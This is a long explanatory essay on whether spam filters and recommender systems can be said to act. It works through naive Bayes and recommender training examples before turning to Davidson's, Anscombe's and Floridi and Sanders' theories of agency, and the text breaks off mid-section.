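# Can recommender systems and spam filters act?

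## What these systems do, and what philosophers mean by an action

A spam filter is a program that separates incoming email the recipient probably wants from email they probably don't. A recommender system is a program that picks a few items from a large stock of videos, posts, songs or products and ranks them for a particular person. Both take in information and produce an output that has consequences. For example, a job offer sits unread in a junk folder, or a video reaches a million people who never searched for it.

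The philosopher Fabio Tollon uses recommender systems and email filters to raise a question about agency, the capacity to act. Both systems respond to inputs, which raises the question of whether their outputs are actions. When a secretary throws away a circular addressed to her employer, she has done something, and one can ask her why. Rust that eats through a pipe also does something in a loose sense, but nobody considers it an act. A spam filter uses arithmetic to do part of the secretary's job.

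### Inside a spam filter

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, an old and simple method. Take an invented mailbox in which half of all incoming mail is spam. The word "prize" occurs in 20% of the spam and in 1% of the wanted mail. Out of 1,000 messages, then, 500 are spam, and 100 of those contain the word; 500 are wanted, and 5 of those contain it. A new message arrives with "prize" in it. It belongs to a group of 105, of which 100 are spam. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

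P(spam | "prize") = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50) = 0.952

If the threshold for junk mail stands at 0.9, the message passes it and goes to the junk folder.

The method combines the evidence from different words by multiplication. "Prize" is twenty times as common in spam as in wanted mail, so it turns even odds into odds of 20 to 1. If the message also contains "meeting", which occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of wanted mail, the odds are divided by five, to 4 to 1. That is a probability of 0.8, so the message now stays in the inbox. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class of mail, which they are not. The result also depends on the assumed share of spam in incoming mail. If that share were only a tenth, "prize" alone would give a probability of about 0.69, and the message would again stay in the inbox.

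The percentages come from counting words in messages that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. This is supervised learning, which means training a system on examples with known correct answers so that it learns to give the right output for each input on its own. The operator (the company or person that builds the system, sets its objective or runs it) picks the threshold according to which mistakes are worse. Setting it at 0.9 amounts to treating the loss of one wanted message as nine times as bad as letting one piece of spam into the inbox.

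In the mid-1990s, administrators filtered spam with keyword rules they wrote by hand, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, and volunteer organisations such as Spamhaus kept shared blocklists. Once spammers began to send from large networks of hijacked home computers, providers turned to classifiers trained on mail pooled from many customers. The biggest providers had the most mail to train on, and their filters came to set the standard for what gets delivered anywhere. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting email threats, lists naive Bayes among the classical methods, which were followed by deep learning and then language models. It also cites a test in which the share of spam that a classifier caught fell to about 90% on a collection of mail it had not processed before.

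Google says in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that its filtering relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback", so a user who reports a message as spam helps to shape later filtering. Google has since added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. By the company's own figures, given in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), this model alone blocks 20% more spam than before. Wen also describes a second model that assesses hundreds of signals whenever a risky message is flagged and applies a suitable protection.

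Microsoft 365's spam filtering separates two steps that the mailbox example treated as one. The filter first gives a message a score, which determines what Microsoft calls a verdict. A score of 5 or 6 means spam, and 7 to 9 means spam with high confidence. The organisation's settings then determine what happens to the message. By default, spam goes to the junk folder, but an administrator can choose to have it quarantined, redirected to another address or silently deleted instead. The same message with the same score can therefore reach the junk folder at one organisation and be deleted at another.

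### Inside a recommender

A large platform cannot score every item on every visit, so its recommender works in stages. The first stage, retrieval, narrows the items to a manageable set of candidates. The second predicts how the user would respond to each candidate at that moment, for example how likely they are to click on it or how many minutes they would watch. The last stage turns these predictions into a score for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

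The same predictions can produce very different rankings, depending on how the operator defines the score. Suppose retrieval leaves three videos, and anyone who clicks on one will watch it to the end. The model gives a two-minute prank a 30% chance of a click, a twelve-minute cooking lesson 10%, and a twenty-minute documentary 5%. Sorting by chance of a click puts the prank first and the documentary last. The expected watch time is 0.6 minutes for the prank, 1.2 for the cooking lesson and 1.0 for the documentary, so sorting by that puts the cooking lesson first and the prank last.

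There are three main ways to train a recommender system. The simplest is supervised learning. The platform logs what it showed to whom and what each person did next, and engineers adjust the model until its predictions fit the log. Each row of the log counts as a separate example.

But a log holds no responses to anything the platform did not show. A contextual bandit gets some of this missing information by experiment. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them must play to find out which one pays.) It learns by trial which output earns the most immediate reward in a given situation, and ignores effects on later situations. It must therefore divide its outputs between those that have done well so far and those it has seldom tried. The reward can be hard to measure. In *Impatient Bandits*, a study with Spotify, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues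 (2023) wanted to recommend for long-term satisfaction, but the full evidence can take weeks to arrive, and quick signals are only a rough guide. Their method combines early and late signals into a running estimate, and in their tests it did better than either relying on the quick signals or waiting for the full result.

Reinforcement learning is training by reward over a sequence of steps, in which each output can change what the system faces next. Suppose a sensational clip earns a reward of 1.0 today, but people who see it tend to stay away tomorrow, when the reward is only 0.2. A quieter video earns 0.6 today and 0.9 tomorrow. A contextual bandit compares 1.0 with 0.6 and comes to favour the clip. Reinforcement learning adds the later reward, usually after shrinking it by a discount factor, written γ, that sets how much the future counts:

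value = reward now + γ × reward later

With γ at 0.9, the clip is worth 1.0 + 0.18 = 1.18 and the quieter video 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41, so the quieter video now ranks higher. If γ falls below about 0.57, the clip ranks higher again. The part of each total that comes from later steps is the output's instrumental value, its worth as a means to later reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls supervised learning and contextual bandits myopic because they treat each visit as if it came from a new person. Reinforcement learning treats all of one person's visits as a single ordered history, so it can favour an offer that loses money today if it makes the customer more loyal. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction, between immediate and cumulative reward. On one view of action, the choice of training method bears on whether a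 system's outputs are actions.

### What the platforms run now

Papers published in 2025 and 2026 show platforms rebuilding these stages around language models while keeping recognisable training methods. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system that YouTube uses in production for both long and short videos. It represents each video as a short string of code words. A language model reads a person's viewing history and generates the code words of the videos the person is likely to click next. The training is supervised, so the model learns to give high probability to the videos that people in the logs clicked. Engineers also use a formula they wrote to assign each click a "reward", which determines how often that click appears in the training data. Despite the name, nothing in this procedure follows a viewer from one step to the next. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval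 for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar retriever in production for Snapchat's short videos.

Netflix has tried a language model at the ranking stage. The system, described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), takes a member's history as text and scores the entire catalogue in one pass. In a large A/B test, which gave some members the new ranker and others the old one, the new ranker produced statistically significant gains. Its stated aim is long-term member satisfaction rather than short-term engagement alone. It learns from records of past behaviour, chiefly long plays and strong explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, with extra weight on the examples the company values more. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes an earlier system that likewise combined predictions of short-term behaviour into a ranking meant to serve long-term satisfaction, and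 leaves further reinforcement learning techniques for future work.

Some recommenders also use reinforcement learning proper. One example, cited by He and colleagues, is OneRec, a generative video recommender that adds reinforcement learning against a reward model. In tests on data from the live-streaming service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that such training shifts a recommender's candidates toward business objectives but can also damage the model's ability to generate good candidates. The paper's own method applies the reward while the model generates its output and leaves the model unchanged.

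X is the most open example of a social feed. The company released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and a copy of its documentation covers an update of 15 May (X, 2026). The system takes candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search over everyone else's posts. A model based on Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and a weighted combination of those probabilities gives the post's final score. In earlier versions, some preferences were written as readable lines of code. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that such preferences are now inside the trained model, which learned from likes, replies and reposts what tends to draw attention.

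### Happenings, doings and actions

The technical literature routinely describes these systems as acting, but that usage doesn't settle Tollon's question. In Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*, the filtering service "takes action on the message". Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, describe newer recommenders that plan and use tools as entities that choose actions. The standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, where an agent is anything that implements a function from percepts to actions. By that definition, a naive Bayes filter connected to a mailbox is an agent. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), objects that Russell and Norvig assume this premise without defending it. The engineers' usage is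 harmless for building things, but it leaves open whether a filter's output belongs with the secretary's act or with the rust. "Output" is the safer word because it does not prejudge that question.

Philosophers ask for more before they call something an action. Four classes of event need separate names.

| Class | Meaning | A human example | A machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happening | An event that befalls a thing | A hand jerks upward because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain | A mail server loses power |
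| Mere doing | Something a thing does that is not an action | A sleeper snores | The server warms the room |
| Action | A doing that is an exercise of agency | A reader shifts in her chair, for no particular reason | None that all sides accept |
| Intentional action | An action done for a reason, under some description the agent would recognise | A woman raises her hand to greet a friend | None that all sides accept |

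The same movement can be intentional under one description and not under another. The woman who raises her hand to greet a friend also stirs the air and, without knowing it, stops a taxi. Her movement is intentional under the description "greeting a friend", because she would recognise that description and can give her reason, but not under the description "stopping a taxi". Wong traces the usual test to Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote *Intention* (1957). By this test, an action is intentional if the agent can say, from her own point of view, why she did it, even if she had not rehearsed the reason beforehand.

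The boundaries between the classes are less clear than the table makes them look. Wong puts the kick that follows a tap on the knee among the things that merely happen to a person, but we could just as naturally say that the leg did something. The kick is not an action either way. The reader in her chair is harder to classify. Some philosophers count small, unthinking movements like hers as actions without a reason, while others hold that every action is intentional under some description, which would leave the third class empty.

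The boundary matters most for animals. Tollon counts their behaviour as mere doing, which puts a dog digging up a bone in the same class as a person snoring. Many philosophers disagree. In the physiological tradition that Wong surveys, an action is flexible, goal-directed behaviour of the whole organism, as opposed to an inflexible reflex, and the dog's digging easily qualifies. The philosopher Tyler Burge extends the idea to certain single-celled organisms. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, suggests that the disagreement persists because philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. The disagreement also affects what it means to call a filter's output a mere doing. On Tollon's view, the same is true of nearly everything animals do, while on Burge's view the filter would lack a capacity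 that some single-celled organisms have.

At least when a spam filter or recommender is running normally, producing its output is something it does, such as sorting the mail, and not just something that happens to it. The dispute is over whether this is a mere doing or an action.

### Is it an action, and is it an agent?

Wong distinguishes two questions where philosophers have usually asked one. The problem of action is whether a particular piece of behaviour is an exercise of the system's agency or merely something that happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all.

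Philosophers of action have worked almost entirely on what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to her. They could start there because they were studying healthy adult humans, and nobody seriously doubts that healthy adult humans can act. They asked, for example, how raising a hand differs from having it raised by a magnetic pulse, or how reasoning out a solution differs from having one come to mind while daydreaming.

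Whether a machine can act at all is not settled, and if it cannot, none of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency. Wong argues that being able to tell a system's normal working from malfunction is not yet a reason to think that the normal working is active in any substantial way. Wong's example contrasts an output that an artificial system produces through learning with one produced by a glitch in the circuit. Similarly, a spam filter might move one message to the junk folder because its score came to 0.952, and another because a faulty memory chip corrupted the score. These cases do differ, much as a raised hand differs from a jerked one. But a clock that strikes noon because its gears have turned also differs from a clock that strikes because someone knocked it off the shelf, and this does not make the first clock an agent.

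The order is not absolute. Wong concedes that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without some idea of which parts of its behaviour might count as actions, so work on the second question always relies a little on the first. Another difficulty is easy to miss when considering people, because a person is a single unit. "The filter" at Microsoft, by contrast, includes a model that produces a score, a policy that an administrator has configured and a separate program that moves the message. Anyone who asks whether the system is an agent has to say which of these, or which combination, they mean.

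Wong sorts the existing ways of deciding whether a system is an agent by the evidence they use. Architectural approaches take internal features of clear cases of agents, such as a faculty of reason, a central nervous system or a living body that maintains itself, and check whether the system in question has anything comparable. Behavioural approaches consider only whether the system behaves like an agent, or whether an observer needs to credit it with beliefs and desires to make sense of what it does. Wong thinks the architectural approach risks ruling out designs merely because they are unfamiliar, while the behavioural approach risks finding agents everywhere, since people readily see agency even in simple shapes moving on a screen.

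## The view that an action needs an intention

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take him to be asking what an action has that a mere movement lacks, such as a sleeper's arm moving when someone tickles her. Most have answered that the person must have meant to do something. If they are right, a spam filter that moves a message has acted only if the filter meant to do something.

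Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calls this view the narrow notion of agency. Its standard version comes mainly from two papers by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Agency" (1971), both of which appear in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### Davidson on reasons and causes

Davidson holds that someone who does something for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. A secretary who throws away a circular, for example, might want to keep her employer's desk clear and believe that throwing the circular away will help. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason for the action. They show what counted in favor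 of the action from her point of view, even if the want was silly or the belief false.

The pair must also cause the action. Suppose the secretary wants a clear desk but also bears a grudge against the company that sent the circular. Either would make sense of what she did, but perhaps she acted only because of the grudge. Many philosophers of the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into an intelligible pattern, and that this has nothing to do with causes. Davidson replied that a pattern alone cannot distinguish a reason she merely had from the reason she acted on, and that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act.

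Davidson holds that something a person does unintentionally can still be their action. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. The man has done one thing, which fits four descriptions. He did not alert the prowler intentionally, but it was still his action, because he flipped the switch intentionally and the two were the same event. The general test in "Agency" is that a person is the agent of an event if and only if he did it intentionally under some description.

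The test works well for mistakes. If someone deliberately empties her cup, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is her action, although she never intended to spill coffee. If somebody jogs her arm, the spill is not her action. Misreading a sign also counts as an action, because the person misreading it is intentionally reading. A secretary who mistakes a job offer for a circular and throws it away has acted too, because she meant to throw away the envelope that contained it.

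### Deviant causal chains

Davidson requires the belief and the want to cause the action in the right way. He gives the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They have caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of causation a deviant causal chain.

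The causal route can also go wrong after the movement. Davidson borrows a case from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally and got the death he wanted, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the steps of the agent's own practical reasoning. Davidson was unsure whether this solved the pig case, and he was certain that it failed for the climber, where the problem arises between the want and the movement. He despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is.

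Ferrero notes in *Intention* that many philosophers think the causal theory depends on a purely causal account of deviance, but doubts that Davidson needs one. Davidson held that no strict laws connect mental states with physical ones, so he had no reason to expect a definition of "the right way" in physical terms.

This makes it hard to use the theory as a checklist for machines. A high spam score might overheat a faulty processor, and the heat might corrupt a record so that the message happens to land in the junk folder. The score would then have caused its usual output, but not through the usual comparison with a threshold. An engineer could identify this as a malfunction because she knows how the filter is supposed to work. But she couldn't tell from the design alone whether the filter acts for a reason when it works properly. If Davidson is right, she couldn't learn this from any specification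 in purely physical terms.

### Anscombe's question

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. Someone who has knocked a cup off a table might answer "I was startled", but that gives a cause, not a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, and it does begin with a question one person can ask another.

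Some replies, such as "I did not know I was doing that", show that the question did not apply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* likewise states that the question has no application if the agent is unaware of doing the thing. The question does apply when the agent replies "For no particular reason", because that reply answers it.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm up and down to pump water, pumping water to refill the supply of a house, and refilling the supply to poison the people who live there. Each of these purposes gives a wider description of the same action and an intention behind the narrower one. For Anscombe, practical reasoning starts from something wanted, and one can keep asking "What for?" until the person says what is desirable about it.

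She also thinks the man knows what he is doing without having to watch himself do it. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun 2016) gives a strong form of her thesis, that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows they are doing it. Davidson disagreed. A man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding. But Davidson still required the man to know what he is doing under some description, such as trying to make the copies. On both accounts, something that has no knowledge of what it is doing does nothing intentionally.

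### Himma's argument about machines

Kenneth Einar Himma applied the standard view to machines in a 2009 paper on artificial agency. He argued that an agent is something that can perform actions. Typing is an action and ordinary breathing is not, because typing is caused by an intentional mental state, such as a belief and a desire or an act of will. (In this technical sense, a state is "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief may be about the weather.) An artificial agent would therefore need to have such states, and they would have to cause what it does. A machine might one day meet this condition, so the argument does not by itself show that machines can't be agents.

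Longin goes further and concludes that no current artificial system meets Davidson's conditions, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data. The conditions require states that are about something in their own right. A map is about a landscape only because people made it and use it that way, and Longin thinks the same is true of the representations inside current systems. By this reasoning, a spam filter's score of 0.952 is about a message only because people built the filter and use its scores that way.

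Longin's argument relies heavily on where a system's states came from, which is its weak point. Evolution and upbringing gave the secretary many of her wants, but those wants are still hers. Davidson treated how an agent acquired his beliefs and desires as a separate question from whether he can act on them. The case against the filter is more persuasive if it rests on what the filter's states do.

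### The lost job offer

Suppose a design firm has just won a prize and mentions it in a job offer. Because of the word "prize", the filter from the invented mailbox scores the message 0.952 and moves it to the junk folder, and the applicant never reads it.

The mistake doesn't settle whether the filter acted, since people's mistakes can be actions too. On this view, the filter acted if some accurate description of what it did also describes something it meant to do. "Hiding a job offer" is accurate, but nothing in the filter represents job offers. "Removing a piece of spam" is inaccurate, because the message wasn't spam. The best candidate is "moving this message to the junk folder", which corresponds to the secretary's "throwing away this envelope". To have moved the message intentionally, the filter would need a belief and a want that together gave it a reason to do so.

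The score has some of the marks of a belief. It responds to evidence, since other words in the message could have lowered it. It also helps determine the output, and it can be mistaken. But someone who believes that a letter is junk will leave it unopened, tell a colleague not to bother with it, and be surprised to learn that it contained an offer. The score only falls above or below the threshold. For Daniel Dennett, whether the filter believes something would depend largely on whether it is useful to describe it that way, but Davidson requires more.

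Even if the score is a belief, it is only about the message, whereas a primary reason includes a belief that the action has some feature the agent favours. Nothing in a naive Bayes filter represents moving the message or what would follow from moving it. A recommender, by contrast, estimates how likely a viewer is to click on a video if the platform shows it, which is at least close to a belief about what a particular output would bring about.

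It is harder to find anything that either system wants. One candidate is the filter's threshold, which reflects the operator's judgement about which mistakes are worse. An example from Anscombe helps show what is missing. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and records everything he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, not in the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

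The spam score works like the detective's record. If the message turns out to be a job offer, the mistake is in the score. A want would have to work like the shopping list and set out how things should be. The threshold does not do this, because it is only a number that the filter compares with scores. The training objective is a better candidate, since it favours classifying spam and wanted mail correctly. But an ordinary supervised filter uses that objective only to train the model, not to classify new messages.

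Here too the recommender has a somewhat stronger claim than the spam filter. It scores each candidate and puts the highest first, much as a person would if she wanted as much of something as possible. If the weights change, the same predictions produce a different ranking, just as a person whose wants change may act differently on the same beliefs. But the operator chooses the weights, and the formula needn't be connected to anything else the system is disposed to do. If an engineer replaces watch time with clicks in the formula, the recommender ranks by clicks. Calling this a change in what the recommender wants adds nothing to saying that the formula has changed.

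Anscombe's test gives a similar result. Suppose the applicant asks why the offer went to junk, and an engineer tells her that it contained the word "prize". Anscombe distinguishes a "Why?" that asks for evidence from one that asks for a reason for acting. The word "prize" is evidence that the message is spam, but it does not explain what moving the message was for. The engineer can say that the purpose is to keep junk out of the inbox, but that is the engineer's own reason for installing the filter. The filter does not know that it is moving anything, and if a person did not know she was doing something, that would be enough to show that Anscombe's question did not apply.

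### Reasons why and reasons for

The word "because" can introduce either a reason why something happened or a reason that an agent had for doing it, and the two are easy to confuse. "The message went to junk because it contained 'prize'" gives a reason why the output occurred. Every event with a cause has a reason in this sense, including rust eating through a pipe. A reason that the filter had would need to be something that counted in favour of the output from the filter's own point of view.

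*Conceptualizing Agency*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zhang and Varshney that builds on Anscombe, distinguishes understanding exactly how a model processes data from understanding why it did something in terms of goals and motives. An auditor could check every multiplication that led to the filter's output of 0.952 without finding out whether the filter had any purpose in moving the message.

One might conclude that the filter fails simply because arithmetic explains everything it does. That is a poor argument, at least for a follower of Davidson, who thought that human actions are physical events with physical causes. What counts against the filter is the absence of any wider pattern of beliefs and wants into which the output would fit. Someone who wants a clear inbox can pursue it in several ways. If her junk folder stops working, she will notice the clutter and try deleting messages or unsubscribing.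 A simple filter will go on giving the same labels while the spam piles up in the inbox. An ordinary supervised ranker will likewise go on sorting videos if the screen that should display them is broken. (Fred Dretske's account of thought governing behaviour raises the further question of whether it helps if a system learned its outputs from their effects.)

The ordinary remark that the filter "cost her the job" is weak evidence that the filter acted. Davidson observes that we describe people's actions by their effects, so a man who moves his finger can also be said to have turned on a light and alerted a prowler. He calls this the accordion effect, Joel Feinberg's phrase, and thinks it applies only to agents. When we say that a ball broke a window, we mean only that the ball's motion caused the breakage. The remark about the filter can be read the same way. The event may still be somebody's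 action under a wider description, and Deborah Johnson looks for the relevant intentions in the people who design and use such systems.

### Infants, animals and idle movements

A view that excludes spam filters may also wrongly exclude babies and animals. A baby who reaches for a rattle seems to be doing more than a baby who hiccups, although she can't give a reason for either. The problem is worse for animals, because Davidson argues in "Rational Animals" that thought depends on language. The commentary *Donald Davidson* links this claim to Wittgenstein's remark that a dog may expect his master to beat him but cannot expect his master to beat him tomorrow. If a dog has no beliefs, it has no primary reasons, and so it never acts. Wong reports that many philosophers used to accept language as a condition of action, and calls it chauvinistic to treat the conditions on healthy adult human agency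 as the conditions on all agency.

Defenders of this view can drop the demand for language and keep its other requirements. A dog that digs where it saw someone bury a bone appears to remember where the bone is and to want it. If it sees someone move the bone, it digs somewhere else. Anscombe discusses intention in animals without requiring that they be able to answer her question aloud. For her, "intentional" belongs to a form of description that connects what a creature is doing with what it is after. Such a description suits a cat stalking a bird.

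A defender of this view can accept that animals and infants act without accepting that spam filters do, even though people say that a filter checks messages in order to keep the inbox clear. Anscombe holds that one can't describe wanting independently of perceiving. A cat hunting a bird perceives the bird and keeps adjusting its movements to catch it, and a filter does nothing comparable when it scores a message.

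Another reply is that the standard view covers only full intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, including goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, and full intentional action. The standard view could be right about intentional action without applying to the spider. This reply is plausible but concedes a lot, because if some actions fall below the intentional level, showing that a filter has no intentions does not show that it cannot act. Tyler Burge's idea of primitive agency is meant to describe agency at that lower level.

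Idle human movements raise a different problem for the view. Brian O'Shaughnessy pointed out that people move their tongues without noticing, and called such movements sub-intentional acts. Helen Steward has defended a similar category, which includes jiggling a foot or fiddling with a ring. These movements don't feel involuntary, as hiccups do, and a person can usually stop as soon as someone mentions them. Yet it is hard to find a belief and a desire that explain them.

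Davidson has an answer for some of these cases. A person who says she did something "for no reason" may mean that she had no reason beyond wanting to do it, and wanting to do it is reason enough. Anscombe's treatment of "for no particular reason" has much the same effect. These replies work for someone who knows she is idly doodling, but not for someone who moves her tongue without noticing, because "I did not know I was doing that" is the answer that makes Anscombe's question "Why?" inapplicable. A strict defender can still insist that the tongue movement is a mere doing, like a snore, but the reason for saying so seems to be more to save the theory than anything we have learned about tongue movements.

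*Agents and their actions* rejects the standard view more thoroughly. It argues that some human actions are not intentional under any description and that there are inanimate agents. A filter could then be an agent without having a mind, but it also wouldn't need anything to set it apart from other inanimate things that have effects.

Sub-intentional acts, such as jiggling one's foot, suggest that a particular action can lack an intention. They don't suggest that something incapable of having intentions can act, because the person jiggling her foot has many beliefs and wants and regularly acts on them. They therefore give little support to the view that a spam filter can act. In Wong's terms, the example bears on the problem of action but not on the problem of agenthood. Himma's condition concerns what an agent is capable of, so it can accommodate the example with little change.

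### Do newer systems have beliefs and wants?

The language models now inside some filters and recommenders are better candidates for having beliefs than naive Bayes is, because a state that contributes to many different answers is more like a belief than a score with a single use. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, argue that such models contain higher-order patterns that can work like categories or regularities. These patterns let a model project to new situations and answer "What if?" questions, although they describe its ability to approximate hypothetical reasoning as still relatively shallow.

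The evidence for wants is weaker. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents from outside, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination. The system contributes the plan and the smaller goals along the way. That may be enough for some wants. A car that needs to change lanes to reach an exit has something resembling a want that depends on a belief. However, Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count systems that only predict and categorise, such as image recognition, as agents.

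How far this applies depends on what the language model is used for. YouTube's PLUM uses one to predict a person's next click. That model may have kept some belief-like patterns from its earlier training on text, but it has no goal to reach and forms no subgoals. The same is true of a language model that only labels a message as phishing. Even if another program moves the message because of that label, the model still has no desire. The case for intention would be stronger for an assistant that manages someone's whole inbox and tries another method when one fails.

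Unlike earlier filters, a language model can also answer when someone asks it "Why?" It might explain that it moved the message because it looked like a scam and it wanted to protect the recipient. Zhang and Varshney dismiss such explanations as simulations of reason-giving, because AI systems lack consciousness and take no part in the shared life in which reasons have meaning. This is a philosophical argument, and a reader who doubts that acting for a reason requires consciousness will not find it decisive.

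Davidson distinguishes between having a reason and acting on it. If the system assigns the label first and then composes an explanation from the text of the message, the explanation might contain an excellent reason for moving the message even though that reason had no influence on the label. To pass Davidson's test, the system would have to have the want and the belief mentioned in the explanation, and it would have to move the message because of them.

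## The view that behaving like an agent is enough

Applying Davidson's test to a spam filter means looking inside it for a belief and a want. Other writers think a system is an agent if it behaves like one. Some of them list features an observer can check. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asks whether treating a system as having beliefs and desires helps to predict its behaviour. A filter could pass either kind of test without passing Davidson's.

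### Percepts in, actions out

Russell and Norvig's definition is the least demanding, since it requires only a function from percepts (inputs) to actions. Wong notes that they apply the word "agent" to everything from simple reactive systems to planners and deep learning systems.

Spam filters and recommenders meet this definition easily. Russell and Norvig point out that a pocket calculator does too, since it receives "2 + 2 =" and displays "4". They add that describing a calculator this way would hardly help anyone understand it, and that they intend the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. That is sensible for engineers, but it means the definition can't be used to answer Tollon's question, and anyone who treats it as a theory of agency has to accept that calculators act.

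Engineers have also used "agent" in its commercial sense, for someone who acts on another person's behalf. In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, presented an email assistant and a music recommender, among other programs, as "agents". According to Middleton's survey *Interface agents*, Maes compared such a program to a personal assistant who works alongside the user and takes over tedious tasks. Her email program, Maxims, learned patterns in how the user handled messages and repeated them. It could also draw on what other users' copies had learned. Middleton classes recommenders as "social agents" because they find items for one person by using the ratings of people with similar tastes. *Interface Agents that Learn* (1997) likewise uses "agent" for a mail filter that learned its user's interests.

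This usage often came with larger claims. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) collects definitions from the period, including one in which agents "think and act on behalf of a user" and another in which they have "their own agendas". It criticizes such definitions for describing agents without defining them. The commercial sense doesn't help decide whether a filter acts. A person who sorts my mail on my behalf must be able to act, but a program might be my "agent" only in the sense that it saves me work, as a dishwasher does.

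### Three criteria and a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give a more demanding list. They start from a human being and ask how much one can leave out of the description before the agent disappears. If all we say about her is that she produces effects on her surroundings, nothing separates her from an earthquake. They put back three features:

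- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system has these features depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable properties someone uses to describe it. An owner might describe a car by its security and where it is kept, a mechanic by its engine and bodywork, and an insurer by its running costs and market value. All three descriptions can be accurate. Similarly, a rock in a thirty-second video does not count as interactive, but it would if the observer could watch for long enough to see the weather wear it down.

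Floridi and Sanders illustrate the idea with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of the roughly 300 positions it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of the same colour for each move, and after a win, three. Losing moves gradually disappear from the boxes, until Menace stops losing.

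To someone who watches a single game, Menace is interactive, because it responds to its opponent, and autonomous, because the board does not fully determine its moves. One game is too short to reveal any learning, but over a tournament its play improves, so at that level Menace is also adaptive and therefore an agent. To someone who can see the beads and the instructions, Menace is not adaptive and so not an agent, because the rule for choosing and updating moves never changes, only the contents of the boxes.

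One of their examples is an email filter, a "webbot" that learns a user's preferences about unwanted mail. They count the program as an agent if an observer can see the mail going in and coming out but not the algorithm by which the program adapts. An earlier treatment of the same example, *Webbot*, calls a filter faulty, or even "evil", if it blocks a message it should let through or lets through one it should block.

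Floridi and Sanders use words like "evil" because their main aim was to show that something without a mind can do moral good and harm. They imagine an observer watching two carers in a hospital through a camera. Both carers respond to the patient's condition, change state without prompting and revise their procedures based on experience. One kills the patient and the other cures her. The observer cannot tell which carer is a human and which is a machine. They argue that if the human's behaviour is an action, so is the machine's. An opponent may object that only the human meant to do anything, but Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to another being's intentions.

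The reply proves less than it seems to. We have no guaranteed access to other people's intentions, but we have much more evidence about them than one camera can supply. We can ask people questions, watch them in other situations and see that they are built like us. An observer limited to a short list of features may be unable to tell apart two things that differ.

### Two filters at two levels

The invented mailbox from earlier shows how much the level of abstraction can matter. The filter had counted "prize" in 100 spam messages and 5 wanted ones, so it calculated a spam probability of 0.952 and sent a job offer to the junk folder.

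Suppose one version of the filter is fixed, so it never changes how it sorts messages. It is interactive because it responds to each message, but it does nothing between messages. A user who sees only the messages and their folders will find that it treats the same message the same way in March and in June. An engineer who can read the code will find the same, so the fixed filter is not an agent at either level.

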